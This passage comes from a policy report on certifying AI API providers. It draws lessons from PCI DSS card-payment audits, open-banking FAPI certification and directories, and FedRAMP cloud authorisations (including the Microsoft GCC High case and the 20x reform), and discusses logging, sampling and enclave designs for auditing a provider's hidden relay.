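Publishing hashes instead of text can still reveal short or predictable requests. Guan warns that anyone who sees such a request's hash can hash likely requests and look for a match. The public records in Wang and Tian's design allow the same guessing. Adding a long random number to each request before hashing prevents it, but only if the number stays secret. AEX includes the number in the signed record, so a public log should contain only a hash of that whole record.

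The certifier can check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. Fernhill first publishes the root of its log, and the certifier then picks entries at random, so Fernhill cannot alter entries after learning which ones were chosen. If 1% of all requests went to the relay, a sample of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one relayed request, by the formula for test requests. In a log of 2^20 entries, more than 99.9% would stay unread. Fernhill can use 640 bytes of hashes to prove that a chosen entry belongs to this log, without revealing the other entries. But the certifier still needs attestation or outside evidence to tell whether the chosen entries are true.

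With sealed storage, Fernhill encrypts each record and someone else holds the key until there is a dispute. If the customer holds it, Fernhill cannot read old prompts, but a customer who broke the rules can refuse to open the record. Splitting the key between the marketplace and the certifier avoids this, and neither could read anything alone. When the retention period ends, they can destroy the key, which makes the record unreadable but leaves its hash in the log, so the proofs for other entries still work.

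An enclave can also release a result without releasing the records used to compute it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, only the overall score leaves the enclave during the audit. A certifier could use similar software to count the August requests that went to companies outside the certificate's scope, and receive only the total.

Even with an enclave, the operator of an AEGIS relay can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites earlier work that reconstructed text from such patterns, and notes that a relay's operator is especially well placed to do this. Padding the pieces to a standard size would hide their lengths, but the prototype does not pad them.

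AEGIS also splits the evidence needed to catch forbidden uses between its operator and the model's developer. The operator knows which account sent a request but cannot read the prompt, while the developer can read the prompt but may see only the relay's account, not the customer's. Neither can connect a forbidden request to a customer without the other. They could do it together if both recorded the same request number, but they would need a rule for when anyone may match the records.

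## What has certification achieved in card payments and bank APIs?

Card payments have had compulsory certification, under a standard called PCI DSS, for about 20 years. The standard reaches merchants that would never have volunteered for it, because a business can accept cards only through a bank, and the bank's contract requires compliance. But its certificates are a poor guide to security. In one experiment, all six scanning services certified an online shop with serious flaws, and hackers stole 40 million card numbers from Target within three months of a successful audit. Bank APIs add a directory that software can check before it connects. This seems to be a strong safeguard, though there is little public evidence on how often certified bank APIs fail.

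### How card companies enforce PCI DSS

Visa developed the first version of the standard in 2004. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card brands founded in 2006, now maintains it. The Council has no legal authority over merchants, so enforcement depends on a chain of contracts, which Park and Hastings (2025) describe in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*. Card brands authorize banks by contract to process payments on their cards. These banks, called acquiring banks, vet each merchant that wants to accept cards and require it to meet the standard.

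Visa also requires banks to register every outside company that acts as their agent, and to make sure each one has validated its compliance or is on Visa's list of compliant service providers.

The evidence a merchant must supply depends on its size. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) gives the usual thresholds, though each card brand and bank can set its own. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by an assessor approved by the Council. A merchant with one to six million may also need an audit. Smaller merchants answer a questionnaire about their own security and pass a remote scan every quarter.

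The scan can check very little of the questionnaire. The most detailed version for merchants had 340 questions, and 271 of them concerned company policies or features of the merchant's software that no scanner can verify. A scanner could check only 31 of the other 69, or 9% of all the questions. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty in the United States for lying on the questionnaire, although a card brand may fine the merchant if a breach follows.

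The Council doesn't publish a list of fines. Park and Hastings cite industry reports of fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which a large retailer could easily afford. They also point out that the acquiring bank earns money from the merchant it is supposed to discipline and could lose that merchant's business by being strict. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of who complies.

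The conflict of interest is a reasonable worry, but their evidence that stronger enforcement produces more compliance is weak. They compare PCI DSS with three sets of laws, including HIPAA, the US law on health data. They had no compliance rate for HIPAA, so they estimated one from the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties / organisations)

This gives about 93% for 2022, when there were 22 penalties among some three million organisations. It would give 100% for a regulator that never punished anybody. The rate for NIS2, a European cybersecurity law, is a forecast of how many countries would write it into national law, so it does not measure whether companies comply.

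### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans directly. They built BuggyCart, a working online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. Six flaws concerned how the shop handled stored card data and passwords, which a remote scan cannot check. Scanners could in principle detect the other 29, and the rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate.

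The researchers ordered scans from six services, four approved by the Council and two that sold PCI scans without its approval. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw active. The researchers then fixed only what that service required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council? | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
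|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

The last two columns can add up to more than 29 because most scanners detected some flaws and certified the shop anyway. For example, all six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. This is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 treated it as one. The last column also includes up to three flaws that merchants may leave unfixed.

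All six scanners missed other flaws. They did not detect that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, and they missed two openings for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The scanners did look for such flaws, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

The paper's abstract counts six scanners that broke the Council's guidelines, but its detailed results count five. The difference seems to be Scanner 2, which required fixes for every flaw it found but missed seven that the merchant should have had to fix. Scanner 2 also wrongly reported the way the shop switched between currencies as an SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get the certificate.

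Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment and produced the same results for a sixth of the price. Because the two shared equipment, the experiment tested only five separate tools, which is too few to say how common bad scanners are. It did not test on-site audits.

### A scan of 1,203 live shops

The researchers then looked for the same kinds of flaws in real shops. They wrote a scanner with 17 tests that would not disrupt a working website, and ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more.

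Most of these flaws were of less dangerous kinds. The most common, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not been altered. Rahaman and colleagues rated it as medium severity. Their counts for the high-severity flaws add up to 334, so at most 28% of the sites had a flaw that serious. That total includes 169 sites that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 112 that ran a vulnerable version of the remote-access program OpenSSH.

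The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each site. Some flaws may also have appeared after the last quarterly scan. The survey therefore shows that many shops did not meet the standard, but not how many of those held a certificate at the time.

### What has changed since 2019

The Council has since replaced the version of the standard that Rahaman and colleagues tested, and the new version addresses the most common flaw they found. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, merchants must now keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and monitor them for changes. Companies must also show that they can quickly detect and repair security controls that stop working. The last of the new requirements became compulsory on April 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's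 *New PCI DSS 4.0 Credit Card Requirements Effective April 1, 2025*. Clearly Payments' *PCI DSS 4.0* counts 64 new requirements and also lists quarterly scans for online merchants.

An official of the PCI Security Standards Council told Rahaman and colleagues in 2019 that the Council kept changing the test sites it used to qualify scanning vendors, so that vendors could not prepare for a known test. The Council also warned or removed vendors after complaints from their customers. In notes from a 2025 workshop, the Council reports that more companies treat the standard as year-round work, though collecting the evidence takes more effort.

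These changes should help merchants that follow them, but they are not evidence that scanners have become better at finding flaws. Repeating the experiment could test that fairly cheaply. The original cost $1,198 in scanning fees, with two of the services on free trials.

### How long compliance lasts

Verizon, which audits companies against PCI DSS, reports results from interim checks several months before the next annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, but only 14.3% met every requirement at the interim check in 2023, down from 43.4% in 2020.

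The companies were usually close to full compliance. On average, 4.5% of the required controls were missing or not working in 2023. They did worst on regular security testing, where fewer than half met every requirement. Verizon attributes part of the decline in 2023 to the work of moving to the new version of the standard.

The sample is also small. Verizon does not give the number of companies with these results, but all its 2023 compliance rates are multiples of 1/63, which suggests that nine of 63 companies passed. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. These companies were customers of Verizon and a few other audit firms, and Verizon warns that they may not represent companies in general.

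In *Beyond PCI*, a presentation for a meeting of the Council, Verizon consultant Breat describes the same pattern as peaks and valleys. Companies prepare for the assessment, pass it and then let their controls slip, which creates "an illusion of security". A certifier that tests only on dates the provider knows in advance would measure the provider's controls only when they are at their best.

Scan results are more encouraging. SecurityMetrics' *PCI Compliance Trends* reports that 75.8% of the company's customers passed their first scan in 2024. But SecurityMetrics sells the scans, and a high pass rate can mean either that customers are secure or that the scans miss many problems.

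### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month for about 250,000 customers. Its role was somewhat like that of an AI relay, since it stood between merchants and the card networks and handled data that both needed to protect. In 2008 hackers installed software on its internal network that recorded card data passing through. Heartland was on record as compliant at the time, according to SC Media's *Visa risk chief*.

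Visa and Mastercard noticed the problem at Heartland through their own monitoring before the company did. SAP's *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009) adds that Heartland's chief executive had relied on the company's successful audit. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. Bank Systems & Technology reports that Heartland lost half its market value and spent more than $32 million on legal fees, investigations and related costs.

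Target's audit was more recent when hackers struck. The security company Trustwave certified the retailer on September 20, 2013, according to written answers that Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, gave the US Senate. Mulligan (2014) testified that the Justice Department alerted Target to suspicious card activity on December 12, 83 days later. The hackers took 40 million card numbers, and Target (2014) later found that they had also taken contact details for up to 70 million people.

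These two cases show that a company can pass an audit and still learn of a huge theft from outsiders, but they can't show how often certified companies suffer breaches.

### Was any breached company compliant?

The card industry responds to such cases by saying that certified companies had stopped complying by the time of the breach. In 2009 Visa said that nobody had yet found a breached company that was compliant at the time. The head of the PCI Council made the same claim, according to Securosis' *A Very Revealing Statement by the PCI Council*. Verizon has said that it never investigated a card breach at a compliant company, and concluded that "Compliance works!", according to Finextra's *Global PCI DSS compliance plummets*.

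The claim may be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard prevents breaches. Most companies fail some requirement at any given time, whether or not anyone attacks them. In figures for 2013 that Digital Transactions reports, 92.5% of companies failed Verizon's interim check. If hackers chose their victims without any regard to compliance, the probability that all n victims would be non-compliant is

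0.925^n

For ten victims, this is 46%, so an unbroken record over ten breaches would be unsurprising even if PCI DSS offered no protection.

A much longer record would be more persuasive if investigators applied the same test before and after a breach. With 100 victims, the probability that all of them fail falls to about 0.04%. But investigators search much harder after a breach, and they have a good idea of what went wrong. If that search would find at least one failure in 99% of all companies, that probability rises to 37%.

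A breach can also be used as evidence of non-compliance. PCI DSS requires companies to protect their systems from malicious software, so an investigator who finds such software on the payment network can conclude that the company broke this rule. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) describes asking the Council in early 2009 whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data, and receiving only an automatic reply by the time of publication. If the answer is no, the industry's claim is true by definition.

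Card brands also have a financial interest in the verdict. The report template in Visa's instructions for investigators, *What To Do If Compromised* (2010), includes a section on PCI DSS compliance, and a finding of non-compliance can justify a fine. Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* calls the argument a clever way for Visa to protect itself in disputes with banks and customers. It notes that RBS WorldPay, another processor that hackers had robbed, also held a certificate.

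The industry's defence of the standard does little to defend the certificate. If Heartland had broken the rules while its certificate was valid, the certificate was misleading. Securosis similarly describes companies that were found non-compliant only after a breach as signs of "a severe breakdown in the certification process". Someone choosing a processor sees the certificate, not the findings of a later investigation.

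A fair test of whether certification prevents breaches would count a year's breaches among companies that held certificates at the start and among companies of similar size that did not. Size matters because large companies attract more attacks and can afford better security. The nearest available figure is less useful. According to eWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2018 report, only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach were meeting the requirement to log and monitor access at the time.

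By comparison, 60.3% of the companies in Verizon's 2023 interim checks met that requirement. The gap between the two figures does not show how many breaches better logging would prevent, although logging may well help companies stop intruders early. The figures are from different years, and the investigators of the breached companies knew that the monitoring had failed. Companies that neglect their logs probably neglect other things too.

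### How certified bank APIs work

Open banking lets a customer allow another company's app to read account data or start payments through the bank's API. It resembles a marketplace of certified API providers, because many banks offer similar services to many apps under a common specification. Banks and apps each need to verify that the other is genuine.

Many of these schemes use FAPI (originally short for Financial-grade API), a set of strict rules for using OAuth 2.0, the protocol for granting access. The OpenID Foundation maintains the rules and supplies a conformance suite. To test a bank, the suite acts as an app, sends correct and faulty requests, and checks that the bank accepts only the correct ones. The suite can also test an app by acting as a bank.

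Brazil has built these tests into its national scheme, Open Finance Brasil. Banks use the Foundation's certification to meet the scheme's compliance requirements, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Open Banking Brazil's Adoption of Financial-grade API (FAPI) & FAPI Certification*. Banks certify themselves, but they run a standard test instead of answering a questionnaire. Each bank pays a fee and runs the tests with some additions specific to Brazil, as described in the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI OP Conformance Testing & Certification Submission Overview for Open Banking Brazil*.

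A second set of tests covers the banking functions. According to Open Finance Brasil's *Guia Motor de Conformidade* (2022), these tests check web addresses, headers, response codes, permissions and the structure of the data. The list is not exhaustive, but none of the checks on it would detect a well-formed reply with the wrong account balance, the equivalent of a well-formed answer from the wrong model in an AI marketplace.

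The tests for apps have gaps. The simulated bank always returns the same consent, whatever the app asked for, according to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI RP Conformance Testing & Certification Submission Overview for Open Banking Brazil*. The test therefore cannot show whether an app respects the limits of each customer's permission. The simulated bank also uses test keys and cannot join the real directory, so developers may have to switch off some of their app's security checks to run the test. They could forget to restore those checks after passing.

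Regulation requires companies in Open Insurance Brasil, a sister scheme for insurers, to renew their FAPI certificates, according to the scheme's *Recertificação OpenID Foundation* (2024). Renewal matters partly because the rules change. The OpenID Foundation now offers tests for the final version of FAPI 2.0, according to its *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing*, and a pass under the older rules does not show that a company meets the new ones.

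### A directory that software checks

Brazil's scheme also has a directory of accredited companies and their software, which Open Finance Brasil calls the "golden source" of this information. An app connects to a bank in four steps:

1. The company behind the app obtains accreditation and registers the app in the directory.
2. The directory issues a signed statement that describes the app and its owner.
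3. The app sends this statement to the bank's server and asks to register.
4. The server checks the signature and the details, and gives the app an identifier for later requests.

Someone who invents an app and copies a certified company's logo cannot complete the third step, because they cannot forge the directory's signature. The bank's software makes the decision, so the check does not depend on a person noticing that a badge is missing.

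In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority decides which firms may offer open banking services. The separate Open Banking Directory lists participating firms and supplies the digital certificates that their software uses to identify itself. A bank can use the directory to check that a firm still has permission.

If a bank checks the directory only when an app first registers, a firm that loses its accreditation the next day could keep its access. To prevent this, either the bank has to check again regularly, or the directory has to revoke the app's certificate and the bank has to reject revoked certificates.

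There is little public evidence on what happens after certification. The OpenID Foundation and Open Finance Brasil explain in detail how to pass the tests, but their guidance does not show how many certified banks later break the specification or expose customers' data. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the BuggyCart experiment for bank APIs. The directory must therefore be judged mainly on its design, which should keep out unknown software but cannot stop an accredited company from misbehaving.

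### Features an AI marketplace could copy

The evidence is strongest for contractual reach. Card brands could impose the standard on millions of merchants through the banks, without persuading them to seek a certificate. A marketplace or payment company could similarly make certification a condition of getting paid. Whoever punishes providers would have to be independent of the income those providers bring in, or the company would have the same conflict of interest as an acquiring bank. The company also could not enforce certification on providers that find buyers and take payment elsewhere.

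A directory is a promising addition, particularly for agents. An agent's software could refuse to send a prompt to any address without a current entry, just as a Brazilian bank can refuse an unknown app. One shared directory would be better than a separate list for each marketplace, because separate lists can disagree. In March 2009, Mastercard's list showed the payment processor Symmetrex as compliant and Visa's did not.

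The directory could also be cheaper to join than a bank scheme. Open Insurance Brasil lists a new FAPI certificate for an API provider at $5,000. That is a small expense for an insurer, but fewer than a third of the sellers' payment addresses that Ling and colleagues examined had ever earned ten dollars. A certifier could charge small sellers much less if it relied on automated tests like API-TAIL, which cost cents to run.

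Debates about certification usually give too little attention to monitoring across many sellers. Visa and Mastercard spotted a breach that Heartland's audit had missed because they saw fraud on cards used at many merchants and could look for what the cards had in common. An AI marketplace could similarly compare complaints, billing records and planted credentials across all its providers, though one case is weak evidence for how well this works.

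The evidence that annual audits and questionnaires work as safeguards on their own is much weaker. Verizon's interim checks also support the use of unannounced tests. The certifier should choose and pay the tester, because a merchant who can choose between Scanner 2 and Scanner 3 has a reason to pick the one that finds seven flaws instead of 21.

Heartland responded to its breach by encrypting card data along the whole route through its systems. According to the Council's 2025 workshop notes, tokenization, which replaces card numbers with substitutes that are useless to thieves, has reduced the number of systems that companies must protect and made assessments simpler. For AI relays, the nearest equivalent is an enclave that hides prompts from the operator, so that the certifier has less of the operator's conduct to check.

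## What has certification achieved in cloud computing?

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, saves federal agencies from repeating each other's security reviews. In the year to September 2025, agencies reused existing approvals 350 times. But in December 2024, FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product largely because so many agencies already used it, even though FedRAMP's own reviewers could not properly assess the product's security. A reform called 20x now replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks, which should catch some faults much sooner. There seems to be little public research on whether certified cloud companies have fewer security incidents.

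### How a service gets through FedRAMP

The government created FedRAMP in 2011, when it told agencies to move to cloud services. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, each agency had until then vetted services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Most certified services have taken a route with five stages:

1. The provider writes a package of documents about its service. The main one is the system security plan, which describes the controls that protect customers' data.
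2. The provider hires an assessor that FedRAMP has approved. The assessor tests the controls and writes a report.
3. A federal agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. It reviews the package and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does, it can start using the service.
4. FedRAMP's central office reviews the package. Once the office approves it, other agencies can rely on the same package, though each still decides for itself whether to accept the risk.
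5. The provider reports regularly on vulnerabilities and incidents, and an assessor examines it again every year.

Sponsors were hard to find. The sponsoring agency pays for a review that every other agency can then use, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. The central review was also slow. According to FedRAMP (2025), only a little over 350 services completed the process in its first 13 years. In October 2024, nearly 90 were waiting for a final decision, which took more than a year and sometimes almost two.

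Over the next 12 months FedRAMP approved 131 services by this route, about five times its earlier yearly average, and cut the final review to less than 30 days. It did this partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. It also changed the purpose of the review from trying to eliminate all risk to checking that agencies have the information they need to judge the risk themselves. Because the review changed, the increase in approvals is weak evidence of how secure the 131 services are.

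FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, says the programme has stronger oversight than before.

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed its path through FedRAMP from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

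The Justice Department sponsored GCC High, approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP's own review began that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travel between Microsoft's servers and where each server encrypts and decrypts them, because an intruder can read data wherever they are unencrypted. When Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, the reviewers asked it to start with email. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption starts and stops. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

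In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High and told the company it would have to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new director reopened the case in 2024, and a second team managed to examine two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. It attached conditions and used a cover report to warn agencies of unknown risks.

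The main reason, given in the team's written summary, was that a refusal would have affected agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had let them adopt it during the review. FedRAMP's public catalogue listed GCC High as "in process", which served as free advertising, and the Justice Department's approval reassured other agencies. Defence contractors bought it too, and some worried that they would breach their contracts if FedRAMP turned it down. As more customers adopted the product, a refusal would have done more harm to people other than Microsoft.

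An AI marketplace would create the same problem if it let providers sell without limit while their applications were pending. It could avoid this by ending provisional listings on a fixed date, or by limiting how much an uncertified provider may sell.

The assessors also failed to stop the approval. Microsoft chose and paid them, as FedRAMP's rules require. A former reviewer said that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns in confidence because it feared they would leave the concerns out of reports on a paying client. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment. It denies that it would approve something it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft supplied every diagram FedRAMP's rules called for. FedRAMP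 put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to an assessor losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.

Several bodies reviewed GCC High, which made it easier for each to rely on the others. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor, since FedRAMP itself decides who may be an assessor. He has a point that FedRAMP was at fault if an approved assessor did poor work. But if FedRAMP had to accept every assessor's report, nobody could catch a bad one before the certificate was issued, since agencies often lack the staff to do so.

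Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for Office 365, replied in *Built on Trust* that the reporting was flawed. Lorimer says that GCC High went through an exhaustive review and that plans to fix remaining problems after approval are a standard part of FedRAMP.

The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. A 2024 White House memo had called for more, a programme able to validate cloud companies' security claims. It is doubtful that the approval fulfilled even the GSA's narrower role, because the second team had written that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

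ProPublica did not trace any breach to these gaps. The case is good evidence that a FedRAMP certificate can be unreliable, and much weaker evidence that GCC High is insecure.

### What Microsoft's security plan left out

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had US workers with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise the engineers. The escorts often lacked the technical skill to understand what the engineers were doing.

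Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement in its security plan, and ProPublica obtained a copy dated February 28, 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan says that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who need access. It does not mention China, that some of these people were foreigners working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan.

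The sentence about escorts was accurate but incomplete, so an official who checked it against Microsoft's practice would have found no discrepancy. To learn about China, the official would have had to ask who the unscreened people were. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Kratos, the assessor, might have asked, since Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to it but not to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that foreign workers were involved.

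The Justice Department had the same problem with GCC High. An employee there told ProPublica that officials learned of the China-based engineers from its reporting. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020 but acknowledges that the written plan did not mention foreign engineers.

After the first story, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work, and the department sent the company a "letter of concern" about a breach of trust, ProPublica reported. The department now requires workers on its cloud systems to come from "non-adversarial countries" and escorts to be technically qualified, according to a later ProPublica article.

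The new rules are better because they cover the facts that mattered, and a certifier of AI providers should ask about such facts from the start. If the form only has a blank for "capacity management", Fernhill can write that it uses "approved overflow capacity" without lying or disclosing its relay. A form that requires the name and country of every company that can read a prompt would force Fernhill to disclose the relay or lie, and a certifier can punish a lie much more easily than a vague answer.

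### Europe's disagreement over foreign control

European governments have also argued about whether a cloud certificate should cover foreign control of the provider. The European Union began work on a common certificate, EUCS, in 2019, and its cybersecurity agency published a first draft in December 2020. France wanted to limit the highest level to providers beyond the reach of foreign law, because a US court can order an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. The Netherlands and several other member states objected that this would shut out the largest cloud companies.

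A 2024 draft dropped the requirement, but the argument continued, and the EU had still not adopted the scheme at the start of 2026. Both sides could accept a common set of technical controls. A marketplace that expects a similar dispute could certify security first and report separately who owns the provider and where it is legally based, so that buyers can apply their own rules.

### The 20x reform

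The GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the old system, a provider describes its security in prose. Under 20x, it has to demonstrate results, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, using software wherever possible. For example, instead of writing a paragraph about how staff log in, a provider might run a daily program that checks whether every account requires a second proof of identity. The output goes into a machine-readable file that agencies can load into their own systems. A provider can also apply to FedRAMP without a sponsor, which removes the incentive for agencies to wait for each other.

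FedRAMP tried this first on services that need only basic protection. It received 26 complete applications and had reviewed 13 of them by the end of September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes the applications' quality as ranging from extremely high to "terribly confusing". A second pilot, for services that handle more sensitive data, received 14 qualifying applications.

FedRAMP published the permanent rules in June 2026 and opened 20x to new applicants in July, several months later than planned. It also renamed its authorisations "certifications" and replaced its three security levels with four classes. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) gives the totals for early November.

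| Class | Nearest old level | Full 20x certificates | Pilot certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | None reported |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | 14 |
| D | High | 0 | 0 |

The one full Class C certificate belongs to Perplexity, an AI search company, and covers its API as well as its business product. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certificate in the same class. Nearly 100 other products have begun the process, including some from Anthropic. With only eight full certificates, it is too early to tell whether 20x works for the thousands of services FedRAMP wants.

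The classes also differ in the evidence they require. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to let a provider reach the entry level with an outside assessment it already has, such as a SOC 2 Type II report. FedRAMP has since accepted SOC 2 Type II for Class A. A certificate based on a SOC 2 report can have the same gaps as the report, whose scope the provider largely chose.

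A smaller change may be more useful to buyers. Since November 2, 2026, product pages in FedRAMP's public catalogue have had a tab for the outside resources within a service's scope. According to FedRAMP's change log, the tab separates resources that hold a FedRAMP certificate from those that do not and shows how the provider uses each. If Fernhill had a FedRAMP certificate and reported honestly, any buyer could now find the uncertified relay there.

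### Continuous checks or annual paperwork?

FedRAMP justifies its 20x program by arguing that annual paperwork goes out of date. In a proposal for new labels, it described the old certificate as "a point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The payment card industry's experience supports this criticism. Most companies that Verizon checked between annual PCI assessments no longer met every requirement.

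Frequent checks can greatly reduce the time that customers are exposed to faults. A fault that appears at a random time between annual assessments lasts six months on average before the next assessment. A daily automated check would find it within a day. If automated checks cover 60% of all faults, and the provider fixes each fault as soon as it is found, adding daily checks to an annual assessment cuts customers' total exposure time by almost 60%.

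Certifiers may end up measuring only what is easy to automate. If the provider in this example dropped the annual assessment, nobody would look for the other 40% of faults. If those faults lasted more than 15 months on average, customers would be worse off than with the annual assessment alone (0.4 × 15 months = 6 months). This assumes that all faults are equally harmful and, optimistically, that an annual assessor finds them all.

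The faults that software misses may well be more harmful than the ones it catches. An automated check of Microsoft's escort system could have confirmed that every unscreened engineer had an escort, and the system would have passed every day even though the escorts could not follow what engineers in China were doing. Similarly, a program can confirm that a connection is encrypted, but a person had to notice that Microsoft's account of its encryption was incomplete.

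Under 20x, providers also design many of the checks themselves. FedRAMP welcomes this because it frees security teams from "checkbox compliance", but a provider can write a check that it knows it will pass. According to FedRAMP's recap (2026), assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, and reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. A certifier should require assessors to read this code even if it doesn't save time, because a check's reliability depends on its code.

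Providers can also stage automated evidence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's flaws from assessors and telling others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture was not charged and says it reported the matter itself. A provider willing to stage a demonstration could also run an automated check on a copy of its system that lacks the flaws.

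Somebody also has to act on the results. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged three agencies to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). The following month FedRAMP tested whether certified providers answered messages to their security inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) reports that some stayed silent even after it asked their government customers to help reach them. Checking for a reply takes little effort, but it revealed certified providers that nobody could contact in an emergency.

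Automated checks are probably a clear improvement for the faults they cover, and 20x rightly keeps independent assessors for the rest. FedRAMP's reports on its two pilots discuss speed, demand and the quality of applications, but don't count the security faults that the new method found or missed. Running both methods on the same services and comparing the results would provide that count.

### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

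Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures how investors react, which is easier to observe than security. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 certification announcements and found that the companies' share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have expected certification to bring fewer breaches, or just more customers.

In an online experiment with 202 people, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* found that participants reacted less negatively to a company's data breach if the company had a certificate from an independent body. If real investors behave the same way, a certificate reduces what a breach costs the company, so the company could have less reason to prevent breaches.

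Sellers of certification make stronger claims. An article by PECB, which certifies people and companies, is titled *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014 2015*. Like the card industry's claim that no breached company was compliant, this would be weak evidence even if true, because it may only mean that few companies were certified.

A larger comparison of certified and uncertified companies would have a different weakness, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are careful and half are careless. Each year, 2% of the careful companies and 6% of the careless ones have a serious incident. Certification does not affect security in this example, but 80% of the careful companies get a certificate and only 20% of the careless ones do.

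| | Careful | Careless | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 400 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 5.2% |

Certified companies have just over half the incident rate of the others, even though the certificate changed nothing. Buyers could still use it to help pick out careful providers. But if a marketplace made certification compulsory because of these figures, the careless companies would get certificates too. The overall incident rate would stay at 4%, and buyers would lose a useful signal.

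Reporting can bias the comparison in the other direction, because certified companies may keep better logs and so discover breaches that uncertified companies would miss. Researchers would do better to count incidents that outsiders can detect, such as the use of planted credentials.

A new AI marketplace could run a much better study than any of these. It will probably have more applicants than its auditors can handle at first, as FedRAMP did. If it audits them in random order, the early and late groups should contain similar shares of careful and careless providers. The marketplace could then test both groups for substitution, false billing and stolen credentials while the late group waits. With enough providers, any clear difference between the groups would be the effect of certification.

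## Who checks the certifiers?

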